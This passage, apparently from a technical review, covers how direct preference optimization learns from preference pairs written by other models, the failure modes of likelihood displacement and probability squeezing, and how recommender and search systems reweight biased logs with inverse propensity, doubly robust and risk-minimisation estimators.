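| None (supervised checkpoint) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | – | 63.0 |

The recipe matched Tülu 3's. It also worked on a second starting model, OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0, compared with 54.8 when trained on its developers' own pairs. Model size was a decent substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the size-based labels, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave a score of 62.9.

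An average can hide benchmarks on which the chosen model is stronger than the target, though. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the target's 31.2, so the target's rise to 42.6 may be ordinary learning from a model that is better at math. The evidence is clearer on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Qwen scores 64.0, below the target's initial 71.3, yet learning to prefer Qwen's answers raised the target's score to 78.6. Training on the Llama pairs also helped raise the target's score on grade-school math from 76.0 to 81.5, although the chosen model scored 75.7.

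Training on the Qwen 3B pairs made the target less safe, lowering its average on tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into harmful answers) from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the response labeled as better was often worse in this respect. This can't fully explain the drop, because the Llama pairs also lowered the target's score, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B. Tülu 3's own pairs lowered it to 79.1, and Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is the prompts, which all these datasets share.

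### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their result for logistic regression, which classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum. Let $\theta^*$ be the correct weights, and let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ be the weights of two teachers. When inputs are normally distributed, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the teachers' angles, with $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, so the first teacher is more accurate.

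For each input, the student treats the better teacher's answer as chosen and the other's as rejected. Where the teachers agree, the two halves of the update cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The component of this towards $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, and it doesn't depend on the student's own accuracy.

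The rest of the direction consists of the teachers' errors. These do harm when they line up with the student's own errors, but this rarely happens if the teachers' errors are random, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of random teacher pairs improve the student if the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. Training has to stop before the errors build up.

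The main weakness of the proof is its assumption that errors are random. Language models learn from much of the same text, and often from one another's outputs, so their mistakes are probably correlated. According to the formula, this causes problems when the model that wrote the chosen responses shares more of the target's mistakes than the model that wrote the rejected ones. That might happen if a developer reuses old pairs in which the chosen responses came from the target's direct predecessor and the rejected ones came from an unrelated model. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no reference model.

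### How good the chosen responses have to be

Geng and colleagues studied what makes a pair useful by building 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models (0.5B to 72B), and having GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. The target model improved more when the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses was larger, but the gains levelled off above a gap of about 0.55 points.

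The quality of the chosen responses mattered up to roughly the target model's own level. Chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, which scores 11.4 points below the target, gave the smallest gain. Above the target's level, returns diminished quickly, and DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. Two datasets made the target worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected ones from a smaller model, 32B in one dataset and 14B in the other. In both cases, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. The authors suggest that when even the rejected response is much better than anything the target writes, lowering its probability suppresses good behaviour.

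Pan and colleagues reached a different emphasis from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint. They collected five responses to each prompt, had a reward model rank them from best to worst, and varied one side of the pair at a time. On UltraFeedback prompts, the results on AlpacaEval 2, a judged comparison of chat answers that corrects for length, were:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
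| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Replacing the best chosen response with a low-ranked one lowered performance by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected response with a high-ranked one lowered it by 2.9. In a more controlled comparison, keeping the chosen responses the same and swapping the rejected ones to widen the gap between them added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points. The researchers conclude that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how good the model can become.

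The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that widening an already clear gap between chosen and rejected responses adds little, and that poor chosen responses limit the gain. The choice of benchmark explains some of the remaining disagreement. Pan and colleagues saw large effects on chat quality, but on grade-school mathematics, going from low-quality to the best chosen responses raised the score only from 79.3 to 80.4. AlpacaEval was also the most sensitive benchmark for Geng and colleagues, whose model scored 15.8 after training on the Qwen 1.5B pairs and 36.1 after training on the 3B pairs.

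They do disagree about whether a model can surpass its chosen responses. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect much of this, but their own theory allows it. They prove that if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

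If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model wrote the rejected responses, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the model ends up exactly as good as the chosen responses. In practice $\beta$ is usually between 0.03 and 0.1, and at 0.1 the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power.

To apply the formula to the heading experiment, suppose heading counts are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and means of 3 for chosen responses, 2 for rejected ones and 5.9 for the reference model. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ then grows by a factor of $e$ with each extra heading, and its tenth power by $e^{10}$, which moves the model's average from 5.9 to 15.9. If chosen and rejected responses both average 3 headings, the model's average stays at 5.9. If the original pairs are reversed, it falls to zero. Geng and colleagues also saw the count rise, stay level and fall in these three cases. The formula describes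 the exact minimum of the loss, which real training never reaches, but it gives no reason to think the chosen responses set an upper limit for the model.

The ceiling is more plausible when the target model supplies the rejected responses during training. Pan and colleagues show that in this setting, DPO with fixed chosen responses behaves almost like SFT on them, and the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2. A developer with archived pairs would benefit from grading a sample of the chosen responses against the target's current answers, as well as against the rejected ones.

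### What happened when open models used the idea

*Olmo 3* applied delta learning to a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Few open models published their reasoning, which made the usual method of pooling and judging many models' responses less suitable, so the developers used the Qwen3 pairs described earlier, built on 200,000 prompts. On a 7B development version, SFT on the 32B model's responses lowered the scores on all ten benchmarks, reducing the average from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9.

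Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 and is much stronger than the target, so this case differs somewhat from the one Geng and colleagues described. The developers guess that imitation had stopped helping because the target had already trained on better examples than these. DPO also raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at a competition problem would succeed, which suggests that it did more than make the model consistent. Three of the ten scores fell. Two, on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, dropped by only 0.6 and 1.1 points, but IFEval fell from 79.7 to 75.2, even though the 32B model is far better at it than the 0.6B model.

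The benefit lasted through the next stage of training. After reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers, the average was 74.1 when that stage followed DPO and 71.9 when it followed SFT directly, with one run of each. The developers found that stopping DPO early was important, so they tuned the number of pairs instead of using all they had. For Olmo 3's non-reasoning version, they added pairs labelled by a GPT judge, and the two kinds of data complemented each other.

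Another open model, Instella-MoE, was later trained on the same reasoning pairs. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), plain DPO on these pairs made it less accurate, while the same recipe caused no such drop in a conventional model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and its training includes mechanisms that spread the work evenly among them. The developers had tuned these mechanisms for much higher learning rates than DPO uses. Once they switched them off, DPO improved the model's helpfulness and preserved its reasoning. A poor first result with reused pairs can therefore come from the training set-up rather than the data.

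### When probability moves to responses outside the pair

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so both can become less likely during training while other responses become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen responses' likelihood during such training. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

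They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

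This can't happen in the table of four responses, where DPO always makes the chosen response more likely. It requires shared parameters, which are also what allow the model to learn from old pairs. A language model represents each word as a vector, and "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so making "Never" less likely also makes "No" less likely. The words that become more likely are those whose vectors align with the difference between the two. Subtracting one negative word's vector from the other's can remove most of the negative meaning, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

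For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts the problem:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset and no training. In experiments with groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, training on higher-scoring groups caused larger drops in the likelihood of the chosen responses, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits separating the two responses was not a useful predictor of these changes.

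Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, but its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and some of that probability shifted to compliant responses. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

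That failure came from on-policy data. When Razin and colleagues used responses from various other models, with human labels, the chosen responses became more likely and refusals didn't drop. Pairs from other models may be safer in this respect because their two responses differ more.

They are more exposed to another problem, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. In the table model, the probabilities in the two gradients cancelled. In real text they don't fully cancel, because once two responses diverge, the model predicts their later tokens in different contexts. The push on a rejected token then acts partly on its own. Lowering one response's log-probability reduces its logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that response's probability, so the likeliest response gains most. Here is the effect on the same four responses of one such push, with a step size of 1:

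| Response | Before | After pushing down S alone | After pushing down P alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.955 | 0.884 |
| Q | 0.08 | 0.037 | 0.094 |
| R | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| S | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Rejecting S, which the model hardly ever wrote, also more than halves the probabilities of Q and R and moves the lost probability to P, the model's favourite answer. Rejecting P instead raises the probabilities of all the alternatives. A rejected response from another model will usually be more like S than P, because the model being trained would rarely write it.

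Ren and Sutherland measured how DPO changed the likelihood of different texts in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and the other texts they tracked all became less likely. Probability shifted to the model's own most likely token at each position, and the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This may be why models sometimes start repeating stock phrases after too much DPO.

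As a remedy, they ran SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer rare. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning 47% of comparisons against it with ChatGPT as judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as making the rejected responses more on-policy, and uses the same reasoning to explain why on-policy DPO often does better in direct comparisons.

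Later work has mostly refined this account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the squeezing effect in models that take images as well as text, and attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers very unlikely. DPO is supposed to push less on pairs that the model has already separated, but it still pushes too hard on easy negatives. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where pushes on rejected responses grow fastest, and counters it with an optimiser that penalises steep curvature.

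Weakening the push against rejected responses can do harm if that push is part of what makes the pairs useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO update into the half that acts on chosen responses and the half that acts on rejected ones, and tracks how each changes the model. Early in training, the rejected half works against the chosen half. Later, it begins to shape behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, and it may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. That would fit the results of Geng and colleagues and of *Olmo 3*, where training on the chosen responses alone did harm, and they helped only when contrasted with worse responses.

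## How recommender systems learn from logs of an earlier system

At the start of training, DPO gives every stored pair the same weight, however likely the target model is to write its responses. Advertising, search and recommendation companies faced a similar mismatch between old data and new systems long before it arose with language models. They usually handle it by giving some records more weight than others.

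Suppose a website shows each visitor one advert. The log records who the visitor was, which advert appeared and whether the visitor clicked, but not how the visitor would have reacted to the other adverts. Researchers call this a logged bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one lever doesn't find out what the others would have paid. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, point out that such logs are biased, because they over-represent the choices the old system favoured, and incomplete, because they contain no reactions to the choices it didn't make.

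The company could test a new system on live visitors, but that takes time and may annoy them. The methods in this section instead use the existing logs to estimate how the new system would have performed. They assume that each record gives a single action a numerical reward, such as a click, a rating or a quality score, whereas preference data holds a comparison between two responses.

### Weighting by inverse propensity

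Take $n$ logged responses from the source model, which this literature calls the logging policy. Each has a reward $r_i$, and the propensity of each is known. The inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimate of the target model's average reward is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i$$

where $w_i$ is the response's importance weight.

The proof that this is right on average takes two lines. For any prompt $x$,

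$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{source}}}\big[w\,r\big] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{source}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{source}}(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)$$

$$= \sum_y \pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

The source model's probabilities cancel, leaving the average reward of the target model's own responses. This requires the source model to have had some chance of writing every rewarded response that the target might write. Otherwise, as Swaminathan and Joachims note, it is easy to construct cases in which learning fails however many logs there are. They add that a logging policy has to explore the *good* actions, so one that spreads its choices more widely isn't always better to learn from.

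In the four-response example, responses A to D have qualities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and importance weights of 1/6, 2/3, 10/3 and 40. Applying these weights to the logs raises their average quality from the source model's 0.552 to the target's 0.74.

But an estimate that is right on average can be badly wrong on any one dataset. A common warning sign is the mean squared weight, which equals the average probability ratio used earlier to measure coverage:

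$$0.60\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 + 0.30\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + 0.09\left(\tfrac{10}{3}\right)^2 + 0.01\,(40)^2 \approx 17.15$$

Dividing the number of logs by 17.15 gives the effective sample size, which is about 58 for 1,000 logs. D alone contributes 16 of the 17.15.

Even the figure of 58 overstates the accuracy of plain IPS. Every logged D adds 40 × 0.9 = 36 to the sum, so the estimate mostly reflects how many Ds happened to be logged. Its standard error with 1,000 logs is 0.11, slightly worse than a developer would get by grading two fresh responses from the target model. With 100 logs, there is a 37% chance that D doesn't appear ($0.99^{100}$). The estimate then averages 0.38, lower than the quality of any of the four responses.

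### Taming the large weights

The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above some limit with the limit itself. With a limit of 10, the standard error for 1,000 logs falls from 0.11 to 0.03. But the expected estimate falls too:

$$0.60\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 0.5 + 0.30\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0.6 + 0.09\cdot\tfrac{10}{3}\cdot 0.7 + 0.01\cdot 10\cdot 0.9 = 0.47$$

This is below the source model's 0.552, so a developer who trusted it would conclude that the better model was worse. More logs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

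The weights should average 1, and after clipping they average 0.7. The missing 0.3 all belonged to D, and plain clipping in effect gives that share of the target's responses a quality of zero. Self-normalisation instead divides by the total weight:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With the clipped weights this gives 0.47 / 0.7, or about 0.67, as if the missing share were as good as the average of the rest. The estimate always stays within the range of the observed rewards. Even without clipping it has a small bias, which shrinks as the number of logs grows. With 1,000 logs and unclipped weights, its standard error is 0.02, about the same as from grading 50 fresh responses, and 50 is close to the effective sample size.

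Doubly robust estimation fills the gap with a prediction. The developer trains a model $\hat r$ to predict rewards, averages its predictions over the target's responses, and then uses the weighted logs only to correct the prediction errors:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_y \pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if *either* the propensities or the predictions are right. Even a crude prediction helps. If the developer guesses 0.6 for every response and clips the weights at 10, the expected estimate is 0.6 − 0.01 + 0 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.65, where the last four numbers are the corrections from A, B, C and D.

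The next table compares the three estimators. The last three columns show typical estimates from 100 logs without clipping, assuming A, B and C appear in their usual proportions. D is absent 37% of the time, appears once 37% of the time and appears twice 18% of the time.

| Estimator | Many logs, clipped at 10 | No D in 100 logs | One D | Two Ds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 1.10 |
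| Self-normalised | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Doubly robust, guessing 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

An accurate guess matters most for the response with the largest weight. If the developer guessed 0.9 instead of 0.6, D would need no correction, and the standard error with 1,000 unclipped logs would drop from 0.04 to 0.005. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, expresses the three estimators in one formula and derives the constant that minimises the variance. In this example the best constant is 0.89, very close to D's quality. But the logs contain the least information about D, so a developer is unlikely to know the best constant in advance.

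### Searching for a better policy

So far the target model was fixed. Training instead searches many possible policies for the one with the highest estimate, which tends to select policies whose estimates are too high. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Faury, Tanielian and colleagues, 2019) connects this to the "optimizer's curse", in which the option that looks best turns out, on average, to be worse than estimated.

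IPS makes the problem worse, because a learner can raise its score by manipulating the weights. Suppose the log covers 1,000 different prompts, each with the probabilities of the four-response example and one logged response. A flexible enough policy could memorise the log and repeat the logged response to each prompt. Each weight is then one divided by the logged response's propensity, and the expected IPS estimate is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.7, three times the quality of the best response. The policy's true quality on those prompts is 0.552, because it only repeats the source model's responses.

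Researchers call this propensity overfitting. It shows up in the average weight, which is 4 here when it should be close to 1. Faury and colleagues describe self-normalisation as a remedy designed for this problem. Here it would divide 2.7 by 4 and give 0.675, which is still too high, but a developer would no longer mistake the memorising policy for an extraordinarily good one.

With negative rewards, the same flaw favours policies that avoid the logged responses. If a team recorded how far each response fell short of perfection (−0.5 for A, −0.1 for D), a policy that never wrote any of the logged responses would have weights of zero and an estimate of zero, the best possible score. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so that avoiding the data gives the lowest possible estimate. This choice doesn't affect how self-normalised estimates rank policies,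 because adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every estimate.

Their main proposal, counterfactual risk minimisation, also takes into account how uncertain each estimate is. In terms of rewards, it chooses the policy that maximises

$$\hat V_M(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}$$

where $\hat V_M$ is the IPS estimate with weights clipped at $M$, the variance is that of the weighted rewards in the log, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is another form of pessimism. Here is what it does to four policies in the example, using expected values, no clipping and $\lambda = 2$:

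| Policy | True quality | Penalised score, 1,000 logs | Penalised score, 10,000 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.552 | 0.547 | 0.551 |
| Always write B | 0.60 | 0.542 | 0.582 |
| Target model | 0.74 | 0.512 | 0.668 |
| Always write D | 0.90 | 0.334 | 0.721 |

With 1,000 logs, the scores rank the policies in exactly the wrong order. The learner would keep the source model and miss an improvement, because D appears only about ten times, too few to justify the change. With 10,000 logs, the order is correct.

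To test the method, Swaminathan and Joachims turned four labelled datasets into simulated logs. A weak classifier, trained on 5% of the data, guessed a set of labels for each item, and the log recorded only how many were wrong. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item for each learner:

| Dataset | Logging policy | Clipped IPS | IPS with variance penalty | Training on the true labels |
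|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

The penalty gave a statistically significant improvement on all four datasets, but the improvement was large only on TMC. Most of the gain over the logging policy came from learning on weighted logs, with or without the penalty. In another test, on LYRL, the researchers made the logging policy less and less random. Once it gave nearly the same output every time, the learned policy did no better than the logging policy's most likely output.

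The variance penalty is awkward to compute during training because it depends on the whole dataset. In *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, London and Sandler (2018) replace it with a penalty on the distance between the new policy's parameters and the logging policy's. Their penalty is simpler and takes less computation, and in their experiments it did about as well as the variance penalty, sometimes better.

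The KL penalty in RLHF looks similar, but it keeps the model being aligned close to the reference model, which keeps it close to the data only if the reference model generated that data.

Faury and colleagues derive the variance penalty differently. They look for the policy that does best under the least favourable distribution within a small distance of the logged one. When that distance is measured by chi-squared divergence and is small enough, this is exactly equivalent to the variance penalty. They also tried KL divergence, which amounts to putting more weight on the records with the highest losses, and it outperformed existing methods on four benchmarks.

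### When nobody recorded the propensities

All of this requires the probability, or propensity, with which the old system chose each action. A company that controls the system can record it, but often nobody does. Sometimes users make the choice themselves, as when they decide which films to rate. In either case, the developer has to estimate the propensities.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) show in *Recommendations as Treatments* that a wrong propensity estimate multiplies an action's expected contribution by the true propensity divided by the estimated one. If the developer in the four-response example gets only D's propensity wrong, this ratio differs from 1 only for D, so the other three responses' expected contributions are unaffected.

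| Estimated propensity of D (true value 0.01) | Expected IPS estimate (true value 0.74) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 0.005 | 1.10 |
| 0.001 | 3.98 |

Overestimating the propensity can at worst remove D's contribution, which leaves 0.38, but the error from underestimating it has no such limit. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, found the same asymmetry when they trained search rankers on simulated clicks with wrong propensities. Overestimating small propensities still worked much better than no correction, while underestimating them could do harm. It is therefore safer to round small propensities up, which is another form of clipping.

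Estimated propensities can work even better than the true ones, as Schnabel and colleagues saw in one of their simulations. In the four-response example, if D happens to appear twice in 100 logs, IPS with the true propensity counts it double. A developer who estimates propensities from the observed frequencies would put D's at 0.02, halve its weight and get the target's quality exactly right. This works whenever every response appears at least once. If D is missing, the estimate is still 0.38.

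### Ratings, clicks and videos

Schnabel and colleagues applied these ideas to ratings, which mostly come from people who expected to like what they rated. They used a model to fill in all the missing ratings in a public set of film ratings, then revealed about 5% of the result, with high ratings the most likely to appear. They evaluated two flawed predictors on this data. One predicted five stars for some one-star films and the other predicted five stars for some four-star films, so the first was clearly worse.

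| Predictor's mistake | True average error | Error on the revealed ratings | IPS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four stars predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The revealed ratings put the two in the wrong order, because they contained so few one-star films on which the first predictor could fail.

They also trained a recommender on more than 300,000 real ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen for themselves. The test data came from 5,400 users who had each rated ten songs picked at random. Weighting the training ratings cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. To estimate the propensities, they compared how common each star rating was among the self-chosen songs and among the random ones. They used 5% of the random ratings for this, so about 2,700 unbiased ratings were enough to correct more than 300,000 biased ones.

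On a smaller dataset, in which 290 people rated coats from an online shop, the researchers used the characteristics of shoppers and coats to predict which coats people would choose to rate. They based the correction on these predictions and used no random ratings. The error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. The datasets differ in too many ways to say whether the lack of random ratings explains the smaller gain.

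Clicks in web search are biased toward results near the top. Joachims and colleagues assume that a user clicks on a result if they notice it and find it relevant, and that the chance of noticing it depends only on its rank. They use that chance as the propensity, so a click on a result that only one user in ten would notice counts ten times.

In their simulations, a ranker trained on unweighted clicks soon stopped improving, and five times as much data made no difference. A ranker trained on weighted clicks kept improving until it approached the performance of one trained on expert relevance labels. On small datasets the unweighted ranker did better, because large weights add variance. Clipping the weights helped the weighted ranker on those datasets.

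They then tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. For a week they swapped the top result with the one at a random rank down to 21 and compared how often users clicked on the same article in each position. The lowest propensity they found was about 0.12, so no click needed a weight above about eight. Using these weights and some 7,200 clicks from three weeks of ordinary use, they trained a ranker that significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned one in a live comparison.

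Swapping results makes the search engine slightly worse while the experiment runs. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) avoids this by using the logs of several earlier rankers. The rankers often placed the same article at different ranks, so their logs allow a similar comparison without a new experiment.

YouTube's recommender chooses among millions of videos, and its logs come from several earlier recommenders. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), Chen, Beutel and colleagues therefore estimated the combined logging policy from the logs and used it to weight the training updates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the weights, the learned policy chose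 each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system had shown it, so the two middle items each got 13.6% of the recommendations and the best item only 4.5%. With the weights, the policy found the best item.

A recommender usually shows several videos at once, though, so putting all the probability on one of them is wasteful. If the system draws $K$ items independently, an item with probability $\pi$ appears among them with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Differentiating this shows that the usual training update needs an extra factor:

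$$K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

With $K = 10$, the factor is about 9 for an item with a 1% probability and 0.02 for an item with a 50% probability. Once an item is almost certain to appear, training stops raising its probability, so other good items can gain. In a second simulation, one item was worth 10 points, another 9 and the rest 1. The standard correction put nearly all the probability on the best item, while the version for $K = 2$ split it roughly 60 to 40 between the top two.

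Chen and colleagues tested both corrections in live experiments on YouTube. Each successful version became the baseline for the next experiment, so the gains can't simply be added up.

### Very many possible actions

The weights become harder to manage as the number of possible actions grows. A search engine that shows five of twenty documents in order has about 1.9 million possible rankings, and the old system will have rarely or never shown most of them. Sequences of recommendations cause the same problem. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the weights of successive recommendations in a user's session. If each of ten steps has a weight of 1.5, the product is about 58.

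One solution is to weight something coarser than the whole action. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, weight each document by its exposure, the chance that a user looks at it. Two rankings can then count as similar if the same documents are near the top, even if almost every document is in a different position. They also add a penalty for shifting exposure away from the logging policy's, which shrinks as data accumulates. The results below are for simulated clicks on MSLR-WEB30k, a public search dataset. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures the quality of the top five documents.

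| Method | 400 interactions | 1 billion interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| Weights on whole rankings | 0.359 | 0.448 |
| Weights on whole rankings, with penalty | 0.359 | 0.449 |
| Weights on exposure | 0.389 | 0.481 |
| Weights on exposure, with penalty | 0.434 | 0.480 |
| Training on true relevance | 0.479 | 0.479 |

Weights on whole rankings did not reach the level of training on true relevance, even with a billion interactions. Weights on exposure did, but with little data they still produced a ranker worse than the old one unless the penalty was added. Weights on exposure can replace weights on whole rankings because, under the assumed click model, a ranking's value is a sum over its documents. The quality of a written answer is harder to express as a sum over its parts.

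In 2022, Saito and Joachims proposed a more general shortcut, which describes each action by an embedding (a short list of features) and weights the features instead of the action. Suppose C and D in the four-response example cite evidence and A and B don't. The source model cites evidence 10% of the time and the target 70% of the time, so responses with evidence get a weight of 7 and the others a weight of 1/3. The mean squared weight falls from 17.15 to 5, so 1,000 logs are now worth 200.

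But the expected estimate is 0.66 instead of 0.74, because nearly all the logged responses with evidence are C, and the method treats D as no better than C. The estimate is unbiased only if the features capture everything about an action that affects its reward. If a developer leaves out an important feature, the estimate is precise but wrong, much as with clipping.

### Deploying the new policy safely

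Even with better estimators, a newly trained policy can be worse than the one it replaces. In Gupta's simulations, rankers trained with doubly robust estimates on fewer than about 100,000 queries were much worse than the old ranker, probably because the reward predictions were still poor. Gupta tested two safeguards. The first is a penalty like the exposure penalty above.

The second, proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), uses clipping, an idea from a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It sets limits on how far a document's weight in the ranking may move from its value under the old ranker, such as half and double that value, and the policy gets no extra reward for going past them. Rankers trained with either safeguard matched the old ranker after about 500 queries and eventually did as well as those trained with doubly robust estimation alone.

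Their results diverged when Gupta reversed the users' behaviour, so that they mostly clicked on irrelevant results. The penalty shrinks as data accumulates, so with enough misleading clicks the ranker learned from them and its quality collapsed. With fixed limits, PRPO lost at most about 10% to 20%, depending on the dataset. At the tightest setting it lost nothing after about 400 queries, but that setting also keeps the new ranker from improving on the old one. Gupta suggests loosening the limits as more data comes in. That makes sense if the main danger is having too few clicks, but it removes the protection if the clicks are misleading.

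## Reweighting preference pairs written by language models

The weighting methods used in advertising and search can in principle be applied to language models unchanged, but in practice the weights become far larger because each preference label compares two responses, each of which is a long sequence of tokens.

### How the weights grow

Suppose the source model wrote both responses of a pair independently. The pair's importance weight is then the product of two response weights:

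$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{source}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{source}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The label doesn't affect the weight. A judge who sees only the two texts would choose the same way regardless of who wrote them, so the probability of that choice appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight and cancels.

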